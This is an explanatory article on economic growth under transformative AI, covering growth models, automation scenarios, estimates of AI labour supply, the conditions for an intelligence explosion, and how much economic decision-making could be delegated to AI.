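# Economic growth under transformative AI, and whether AI could take over the management of the economy

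## Growth, transformative AI and economic management defined

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable human work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Economists and AI developers disagree about how it would affect economic growth. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for well over a century, but some people in the AI industry expect growth of 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year. A related dispute is over how much economic decision-making people would or should hand over to AI. People now decide what firms make, what goods cost, how high taxes are and what the law allows. AI that could do most human work could presumably make many of these decisions too.

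### Output and the inputs behind it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the total for all countries. Economists correct both for inflation, so that "real" growth means more or better goods and services rather than higher prices. The correction is imperfect. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes work by the economists Coyle and Poquiz on what GDP misses, such as free digital goods and better quality in personalised services. AI could therefore improve people's lives in ways that growth figures don't measure.

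A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual inputs are labour and capital, which means produced means of production such as machines, buildings and computer chips. The best-known formula is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain. The exponents come from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth. In a competitive economy, the exponent on labour equals the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 60 percent today, so an exponent of 0.7 is a little high but close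 enough for illustration.

If A is 1 and the economy has 100 units each of capital and labour, output is 100. Doubling capital alone raises output to only 123.1, and doubling it again, to 400 units, raises output to 151.6. The first 100 extra units of capital add 23.1 to output, while the next 200 add 28.5, or about 14 per hundred. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. It happens because a fixed number of workers are eventually fully occupied running the existing machines. Doubling both capital and labour from their original levels doubles output to 200.

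Nobody observes A, or total factor productivity (TFP), directly. Economists measure how fast output, capital and labour grew, and attribute to A the output growth that capital and labour don't account for. If output grew by 2.6 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, then capital accounts for 0.9 points (0.3 × 3), labour for 0.7 (0.7 × 1) and TFP for the remaining 1.0. Labour productivity is a simpler measure, defined as output per hour worked. It can rise without any change in A if workers get more machines. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts US labour productivity growth at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate during the 1995–2004 boom.

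### Why an idea differs from a machine

TFP rises largely because people find better ways of doing things. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work that won Romer a Nobel prize, explains that such ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Ordinary goods are rival. If one patient uses an hour of a surgeon's time, no other patient can have that hour. Oral rehydration therapy, one of Romer's favourite examples of an idea, is a recipe of water, salts and sugar that saves children from dying of diarrhoea, and using it to treat one child doesn't stop anyone from using it to treat another. Because ideas are nonrival, a single idea such as the code for the first spreadsheet can make any number of workers more productive, while one more computer does so for one worker.

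This leads to increasing returns. A firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory with identical staff, without inventing the product again. Since doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output, doubling the ideas as well must more than double it. In the formula above, doubling capital and labour raises output from 100 to 200, and doubling A too raises it to 400.

A trained AI model is non-rival, since anyone who holds the file can copy it, but every running copy uses chips and electricity, which are rival. Chips are also an accumulable input, meaning one that people can increase by investing output. Human labour is not accumulable in this sense, because an economy cannot invest output to produce more workers as it can to produce more chips. Much of the argument about explosive growth depends on whether chips and robots could do people's work well enough to remove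 this limit.

### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. For capital and labour, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

Suppose an economy gives capital and labour equal weight and produces an output of 100 from 100 units of each. If its capital grows a hundredfold, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 198 and can never exceed 200 however much capital is added, because a shortage of either input caps output when the elasticity is below one. With an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, output reaches 1,000. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, output reaches 5,050 and from there grows almost in proportion to the stock of machines.

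*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the theory, reports that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is not above one today. Economists also apply this measure to tasks. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity across tasks at 0.5, but note that estimates range from below one to above one. A low value makes the "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) important. These are essential tasks that improve slowly and limit everything else.

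### A higher level, a higher rate, or a singularity

"AI will boost growth" can mean three different things. The first is a level effect, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old rate. Suppose the earlier Cobb-Douglas economy with 100 workers saves and invests a fifth of its output each year, while 5 percent of its capital wears out. Each addition to capital raises output by less than the last, so growth stops at about 725 units of capital and an output of 181, where all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital. If the saving rate then rises to 30 percent, output grows until it levels off at about 216, a gain of 19 percent, and growth is again zero in this simple example.

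During the climb, of course, the economy does grow faster. A few good years are therefore weak evidence that anything lasting has changed.

A lasting rise in the growth rate needs a different model. Jones's review of Romer describes the simplest, the AK model, in which output is A × K and every machine adds as much output as the one before. The growth rate is then the saving rate times A, minus depreciation. With A at 0.4 and depreciation at 5 percent, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output grows by 3 percent a year. If it saves 30 percent, it grows by 7 percent a year indefinitely, whereas the same increase in saving gave the Cobb-Douglas economy only a one-time rise in output.

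In a growth singularity, output becomes infinite within a finite time. Suppose that growth is 3 percent a year at today's output, and that the growth rate rises in proportion to output. Output doubles after about 17 years, again after another 8, and again after another 4, and would become infinite 33 years from the start. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must fail by then, and it doesn't forecast what would happen at that date. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) shows a curve of this kind that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. The curve reaches infinity by 2047.

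Growth can also keep accelerating without a singularity. In one case that Trammell and Korinek work through, robots build more robots and get better at it, so their number doubles in the first year and triples in the second. The growth rate rises without limit, but output on any given date is finite.

### What counts as explosive

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. Erdil and Besiroglu also use 30 percent, but they measure it from the highest real gross world product of any earlier year. If a war or pandemic cut output from 100 to 60, and it recovered to 84 the next year, that 40 percent growth would pass a simple 30 percent threshold but not Erdil and Besiroglu's, which would require output above 130.

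Read literally, neither definition requires the growth to last. If, within four years, AI took over most jobs and tripled world output, growth would average about 32 percent a year, which is explosive on both definitions. Growth could then fall back to 2 percent, and the episode would have been a level effect.

A claim about the level of output can be converted into a claim about its growth rate, and vice versa. If output multiplies by n in T years, its average annual growth rate is n^(1/T) − 1. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise over the same period requires about 16.6 percent.

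| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 |

The top row is roughly how fast output per person has grown in the richest economies since about 1900. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) answers "probably not", but still takes 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, which would double output in about 15 years. The industry predictions it lists go as high as the bottom row. For a rate in between, AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy's comparison that ten years of 20 percent growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth-century pace, a span that took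 people from covered wagons to rocket ships.

The growth rate and the level of GDP can also give very different impressions of the same future. In the most extreme of the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues model, US growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, but GDP that year is only 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, because most of the acceleration has just begun.

### Transformative AI, and AI in late 2026

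Several researchers define transformative AI by its effect on growth. Davidson cites Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague, who defines it as AI that drives world growth to 20–30 percent a year. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as total factor productivity (TFP) growth of at least three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1 percent a year, TFP growth of 3 percent would qualify.

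These definitions are awkward for studying whether transformative AI would speed up growth. Under Cotra's, it does so by definition, and the only open question is whether such AI arrives. Trammell and Korinek come closer to a definition based on ability. They call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. Defining transformative AI by the work it can do leaves more questions about its effect on growth open. AI might do most human work and shift income massively from workers to the owners of machines while growth stayed well below 30 percent.

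AI in late 2026 could do a great deal of cognitive work but much less physical work. The strongest models worked as AI agents, systems that take actions on someone's behalf, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were also producing new mathematics. Moll and Imas, despite their doubts about growth, wrote in September that the explosion in capabilities was already happening, and linked to OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Robotics had progressed more slowly. Korinek and colleagues found that the effects on the labour market were still fairly muted despite rapid growth in use, which could mean that the effects would stay small or that a much larger change was just starting. AI was not yet transformative, because it was not doing most of the economy's work.

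### Who manages an economy, and how much they could hand over

Korinek and colleagues count management among the cognitive occupations that AI may automate. Economic management in the broad sense means deciding what an economy produces, who produces it, at what price and under which rules. It happens at four levels.

Inside firms, managers decide what to make, whom to hire and where to invest. In markets, prices result from many separate offers to buy and sell rather than from one person's decision, and an AI agent could make those offers for its owner. Public policy covers the decisions of governments and central banks, such as taxes, interest rates and budgets. All three levels operate under property, contract and competition law, and under constitutional rules about who may set taxes or interest rates. Central planning, in which one authority allocates resources by instruction, would replace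 most of the market level and remove much of firms' freedom to decide.

At each level, people can delegate to different degrees. An AI system can advise while a person decides, make decisions that take effect unless a person vetoes them, or decide alone. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | AI advises | AI decides, humans can veto | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | It recommends a supplier and a manager signs the contract | It orders stock overnight and a manager can cancel by morning | It chooses suppliers, orders and pays |
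| Markets | It ranks offers and the buyer picks one | It buys, and the buyer has a day to cancel | It negotiates with other agents and settles at once |
| Public policy | It gives a central bank's committee a forecast | Its interest rate takes effect unless the committee votes it down | It sets the interest rate by law |
| Rules | It drafts a competition law for parliament | Its draft becomes law unless parliament rejects it in time | It amends the law without a vote |

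The step from advice to veto matters because it changes what happens when people do nothing. If a committee is busy, divided or unsure, the old interest rate stays in place when the AI only advises, but the AI's rate takes effect when the committee only holds a veto. A veto also works only if people have the time and understanding to use it. A manager can check one large order a night, but a firm whose AI makes ten thousand price changes an hour has in practice let it decide alone, even if its procedures include a veto, because nobody can check that many.

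The levels differ in how easily people could undo a mistake. If an AI system runs a firm badly, competitors can take its customers, and courts and regulators can step in. If an AI system sets taxes badly, a legislature can take the power back. Mistakes in the rules are harder to reverse because the rules determine who has the authority to reverse decisions.

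## When machines can replace workers in producing goods

The simplest argument for much faster growth doesn't require AI to discover anything. It requires only machines that can do people's work, including the work of building more machines. The argument has four premises:

1. The supply of human labour grows only as fast as the population.
2. Adding capital to a fixed number of workers brings diminishing returns.
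3. AI and robots that can do everything workers do remove this limit, because a firm that is short of workers can buy more.
4. People can invest the extra output in more of these machines, which then produce more output to invest.

Trammell and Korinek show that without better technology or machines that can replace workers, extra investment raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Rich countries kept growing because new technology made each hour of work more productive. Output already pays for capital that produces more output, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, but diminishing returns mean that each round of investment adds less than the last. If people could accumulate "AI labour" in the same way as capital, each round need not add less.

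### Growth in a fully automated economy

Suppose that machines can do every job, so that total output is what the machines produce plus what people produce:

Y = A × K + B × L

K and L are capital and labour as before, and B is what one worker produces in a year. A is now what one unit of capital produces in a year or, as Trammell and Korinek put it, how many machines a machine can build per year. Only capital can be accumulated, so what workers produce eventually becomes a negligible part of output, and output is close to A × K, as in the AK model.

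Each year the economy saves and invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its capital wears out. Next year's capital is therefore:

K + sAK − dK = K × (1 + sA − d)

Capital grows at the rate sA − d, and since output is A times capital, output grows at the same rate.

Two hypothetical economies each lose 5 percent of their capital a year. The first has capital worth three years of output, so A is one third. If it saves 25 percent of its output, it grows by about 3.3 percent a year, which is modest for an economy where machines do all the work. The second has capital worth one year of output, so A is 1. If it saves 40 percent, it grows by 35 percent a year, which is explosive. The table also shows growth when only A or only the saving rate changes.

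| Saving rate | Capital worth three years of output | Capital worth one year of output |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 35% |

Most of the difference comes from how long a machine takes to produce output worth its own cost. If it takes three years, growth is only 28.3 percent even if people invest everything and consume nothing. If people save 25 percent, growth of 30 percent requires machines that produce that much in less than nine months. Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth, because the machines also have to be cheap compared with what they produce.

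People's share of output can shrink quickly without anyone producing less. Suppose people produce 60 of an economy's 100 units of output and machines produce the other 40. If the payback period for machines is one year and 40 percent of output is saved, output rises to 138 after one year, 189 after two and 259 after three. After ten years it is about 2,170, and the 60 units that people still produce are less than 3 percent of the total.

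Accumulating machines can sustain growth even if they are imperfect substitutes for workers, but only if the elasticity of substitution is above one. Take an economy that gives capital and labour equal weight and makes 100 units of output from 100 units of each. With an elasticity of 2, an extra unit of capital adds half a unit of output at first, and never less than a quarter of a unit, however much capital accumulates. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year and people save 30 percent of their income, the economy can grow by at least 2.5 percent a year indefinitely. With an elasticity of 1 or less, the output added by an extra machine falls towards zero and growth stops.

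### Why this growth is steady

The growth rate sA − d does not depend on K, so an economy with a thousand times as many machines grows no faster. At 35 percent a year, output doubles every 2.3 years and reaches about 20,000 times its starting level after 33 years. By contrast, output in the earlier example of a singularity became infinite in the same 33 years.

Trammell and Korinek show that steady technical progress, which gives steady growth in today's economy, would give accelerating growth in a fully automated one. If A grows by 2 percent a year, for example, a growth rate of 35 percent rises to 44 percent after ten years and 75 percent after 35 years. A singularity would need technology to improve faster as output grew, which could happen if AI also did the research.

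### Automating some of the work

Automating most work has a much smaller effect than automating all of it. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, with exponents of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour, automating a fifth of workers' tasks moves a fifth of labour's exponent to capital, raising capital's exponent to 0.44. Returns to capital still diminish, so lasting growth depends on technology. Capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, and the long-run growth rate is TFP growth divided by one minus capital's exponent.

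| Share of workers' tasks that machines do | Exponent on capital | Long-run growth if TFP grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 0.93 | 14% |
| 100% | 1.00 | keeps accelerating |

These are the rates at which growth would eventually settle, and at the higher levels of automation that could take decades.

The table's results are also favorable to partial automation, because in a Cobb-Douglas economy plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which every task is essential. Suppose the elasticity across tasks is 0.5 and 100 workers produce 100 units of output without machines. If machines take over half of the tasks, the workers concentrate on the other half, and output can rise to at most 400 however many machines there are. If machines do 90 percent of the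 tasks, the limit is 10,000, and only full automation removes the limit entirely.

Partial automation in this economy works like technology that makes workers more productive. If people automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, and capital is plentiful, output grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the rate of the past century. The theory therefore predicts that automation can continue for a long time without growth accelerating, as long as people still do some essential work. Jones likewise argues that growth accelerates only after people automate the vast majority of weak links. Korinek and colleagues model the automation of cognitive work only, and in their modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

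Partial automation can have a large effect in one case, when machines replace workers only in making machines, because the stock of machines can still grow very fast. Trammell and Korinek combine this with a Cobb-Douglas formula for consumer goods. With an exponent of 0.3 on capital, 35 percent growth in machines would give about 9 percent growth in consumption, and workers' share of the income from making consumer goods would stay constant. But this result relies on an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour of exactly one. If it were lower, scarce labour would hold back consumption however many machines there were.

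Full automation would still leave some inputs that people cannot make more of, such as land. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at below 5 percent. If that share stayed at 5 percent and machines did everything else, capital's exponent would be 0.95, and TFP growth of 1 percent a year would eventually produce economic growth of 20 percent a year. Without technical progress, growth would slow gradually. The economy that began by growing 35 percent a year would still be growing about 23 percent a year after expanding a thousandfold.

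### Whether saving and the price of machines would stay constant

The saving rate in rich countries has been roughly constant for about a century, but full automation could raise or lower it. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more than people who live on wages, so a shift of income towards owners of capital would tend to raise saving. If retirees who want to spend soon own most of the capital, saving could fall instead.

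High returns would also give people a strong reason to save. With a one-year payback and 5 percent depreciation, someone who gives up one unit of consumption today can have 1.95 units next year. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines keep improving, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating, unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

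The 5 percent depreciation rate in the worked cases may be too low. It suits buildings better than computer chips, which owners replace much sooner. At 25 percent, the economy that grew by 35 percent a year would grow by 15 percent, and the one that grew by 3.3 percent would shrink.

The price of machines determines how many of them a given amount of saving can buy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. Shortages of parts would push the price of machines up.

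Firms might eventually replace workers even if robots never became cheaper. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots can do any job but are expensive. Firms invest in ordinary equipment at first. As equipment becomes plentiful, each extra piece adds less to output and each extra worker adds more, until a robot worker is the better investment. If the production function has exponents of 0.3 on equipment and 0.7 on labor, and robots wear out as fast as other equipment, robots become the better investment once equipment per worker exceeds about 43 percent of a robot's price.

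If a robot able to replace one worker costs $1 million, and the economy's capital per worker is $200,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, robots would become worth building in just under 40 years. At $500,000 each, they would be worth building in three or four years. As long as such a robot is possible at some price, a lower price mainly brings the date forward.

### How fast AI labour is growing

AI chips allow a partial test of the argument, because they already supply a kind of labour that firms can buy. In an October 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* series, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. It may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that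 the evidence for this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November that the number of agents the chips could run had grown 4.6-fold, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. In the model's terms, some of the growth came from adding machines and some from better machines, and the improvement in machines is what turns steady growth into accelerating growth.

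Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many hours of work AI chips could supply. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips could be made from 2025 through 2027, and then estimate how many agents each chip could run. Running day and night, agents using the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. But the estimate counts only hours, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

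So the supply of AI labour is growing far faster than 30 percent a year. This does not yet confirm the accumulation argument, in which the machines' own output pays for the next machines, because much of the money for chips has come from older businesses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

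A small sector can grow this way by taking a larger share of the economy's investment, but only for a few years. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information processing equipment at less than 2 percent of GDP in 2024. If that share started at 2 percent and doubled every year, it would reach 64 percent after five years. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that speeding up chip production further would require "dramatic economic changes".

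Whether revenue from AI labour can fund its expansion depends on what customers will pay. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. One year's revenue would then cover roughly three to five years of capital spending at the present pace. But prices would probably fall as the number of agents grew, and revenue must also cover electricity and staff. If the leading developers' revenue instead kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Li and Bye think a glut of agents is possible, but Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found demand growing much faster than capacity, which suggests any glut had not yet arrived.

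### Why robots matter to the argument

Software is much easier to copy than robots are to build. Once a company has trained a model, it can run another copy on any suitable chip and replace the old version with a better one on all its chips at once. Every robot needs its own motors, metal and time in a factory, and a better body design doesn't improve the robots already at work.

But agents that exist only as software cannot mine copper, build a data centre or repair the machines in a chip factory. As long as people do that work, adding agents increases only one input among several, and returns to it diminish. The accumulation argument applies in full only when machines can do the physical work of making more machines. Trammell and Korinek report little evidence so far that machines making machines is driving growth in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

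## When AI does the research

AI that makes goods and machines can keep an economy growing, but AI that also does research could make growth accelerate towards a singularity. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists have since shown that whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

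### The idea production function

An idea production function relates the flow of new ideas to research effort and existing knowledge. In the simplest version, close to one that Aghion, Jones and Jones used to examine Good's argument, a machine improves itself and no other input matters:

dS/dt = S^(1 − b)

In this model, the machine's capability S rises at the rate dS/dt = S^(1−b), where b measures how much harder each further improvement gets. Dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate, S^(−b). If b is positive, this rate falls as the machine gets better. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. The rate rises with capability only if b is negative, in which case S becomes infinite at a finite date.

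The table shows three machines that start with a capability of 1 and at first improve at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| Value of b | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

After two years, the best and worst of the three paths differ by only about 2 percent. Early data on self-improvement would therefore be of little help in telling which path AI was on.

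The single number b combines two forces. Jones separated them in a 1995 model, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out and adapts to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive because people find the easy ideas first. If L is a fixed number of people, progress slows.

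If A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, so b equals β − λ. Self-improvement explodes if λ is larger than β.

Researchers usually report the returns to research as the ratio λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the ratio is 1.2, doubling the effort more than doubles the automated workforce, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. Progress fades if the ratio is 0.8, because the workforce then less than doubles.

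### Spillovers and reinvested output

AI could improve chips as well as AI software. Better chips increase the supply of AI labour, and a richer economy can spend more on chips, which increases it further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, NBER Working Paper 35155) combines these feedback loops in one model, where progress in one field can offset diminishing returns in another.

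They describe diminishing returns in each field with one number, β/λ, the inverse of the returns to research. It is the number of times research effort must double for each doubling of technology to keep progress from slowing. They use 1 for software, 0.2 for computer hardware and 3.1 for research in general. For general productivity to keep growing by 1 percent a year, for example, research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year.

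Suppose that the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent, and that AI does a share f of the tasks in some field. Research effort there rises by f percent. What happens next depends on the field:

- Software eventually improves by f/1 percent.
- Hardware improves by f/0.2 percent, or 5f.
- General productivity rises by f/3.1 percent. Some of the extra output goes into ordinary capital, which raises output again. With a labour share of 0.6, the total gain in output is f/(3.1 × 0.6), or 0.54f.
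- In the production of goods and services, the same reinvestment brings the gain in output to f percent.

All four gains lead to more AI labour, through more efficient software, better chips or more spending on chips. If together they add more than the original 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the last. The condition for explosive growth is therefore:

f(software)/1 + f(hardware)/0.2 + f(general research)/(3.1 × 0.6) + f(production) > 1

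If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left side is 7.54 × f, which exceeds one when f is above about 13 percent.

| Where AI does part of the work | Sum at full automation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | Never above one |

Even if AI did all software research, that alone would bring the sum only to the threshold of exactly one, and software would improve exponentially without accelerating. Automating all production alone would also bring the sum to exactly one, giving the steady growth of an economy where machines do all the work but don't get better. Automating all general research alone would bring it to only 0.54.

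These thresholds are surprisingly low, and they depend on a Cobb-Douglas formula. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes there are no bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. They show that automation could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, but only if AI took over new tasks fast enough.

If the economy is only just above the threshold, output might still take many decades to become very large. But growth would rise well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that 8 percent automation is enough to double the economy's long-run growth.

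Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, a singularity follows within six years. In the condition above, software contributes 1 and the other sectors add 0.33, for a sum of 1.33. If the value for software were 1.5 instead of 1, software would contribute only 0.67, and the sum would be just under one.

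Hardware supplies 0.25 of that 0.33 margin. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that new chips typically need years of manufacturing and construction. Six years leaves time for only a few rounds of the hardware loop, so I trust the direction of this result more than the date.

### The long-run record

The historical argument for explosive growth is that a loop of this kind operated for most of human history. Before about 1800, better technology mostly increased the population rather than incomes, and the larger population then had more ideas for improving technology. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 and found, in Ord's summary, that over the past million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. That relationship gives a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like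 the one Roodman fitted to world output.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa first and Tasmania near the bottom, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and Eurasia had other advantages, such as more plants and animals suited to farming.

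The loop broke when people in the richest countries, from the nineteenth century, began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people. AI could restore the loop, because extra output can buy chips that run more automated researchers. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth relies on this reasoning.

One objection is that the early data are poor. Historians estimate ancient populations from sparse evidence and estimate output by assuming that most people lived near subsistence, so the smoothness of the growth curve may partly reflect these assumptions. But the basic acceleration doesn't depend on precise data. If there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 200 million in the year 1, the population grew by about 0.04 percent a year. From then until today's 8 billion, it grew by about 0.18 percent a year. Doubling or halving the earliest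 figure barely changes the comparison.

The shape of the acceleration is much less certain. The same data fit a history of slow growth with a single break at the Industrial Revolution. That break might have had causes that had little to do with population, such as coal or new institutions. The economist Robin Hanson instead sees a series of jumps in the growth rate. In his rough figures, the economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and they don't show that AI would cause a third.

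The most recent 150 years are also the best measured, and output per person in the leading economies grew steadily over that time. On Roodman's curve, growth would have kept rising. Falling birth rates can explain why it didn't rise, and Jones's model can explain why it didn't slow, since countries kept moving more people into research. With diminishing returns of 3.1, productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 150 years would require the number of researchers to grow about a hundredfold. The steady growth so far is therefore compatible with a future growth explosion, but electricity and computers did not set one off.

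### Disputes over the returns to software research

The values in the explosion condition are uncertain, and the software value matters most because it is so close to the threshold for an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of the returns to software research. The last column of the table converts these estimates into the measure of diminishing returns used above.

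| Field | Returns to research | Range | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. These differences greatly affect how fast AI would progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, with no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

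Tadepalli's October paper argues that AI must become able to do more research tasks and do them with less computing power, because many weak researchers can't always replace one good one. An explosion without extra chips or people requires returns above one on both improvements.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing growth in AI efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithmic terms) by growth in research staff (0.86). For capability, he uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45,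 well above one.

When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws only cover the range of published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the draws. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling even faster, about every 3.6 months. In this model, though, faster growth in capability would make little difference, because efficiency is usually the tighter constraint.

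In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask instead whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to sustain its own acceleration. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They estimate that the acceleration sustains itself if a one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

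Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from little or no clear benefit from AI to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9 percent per point, which makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would work out to 4.4 percent per point.

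But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the gain would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

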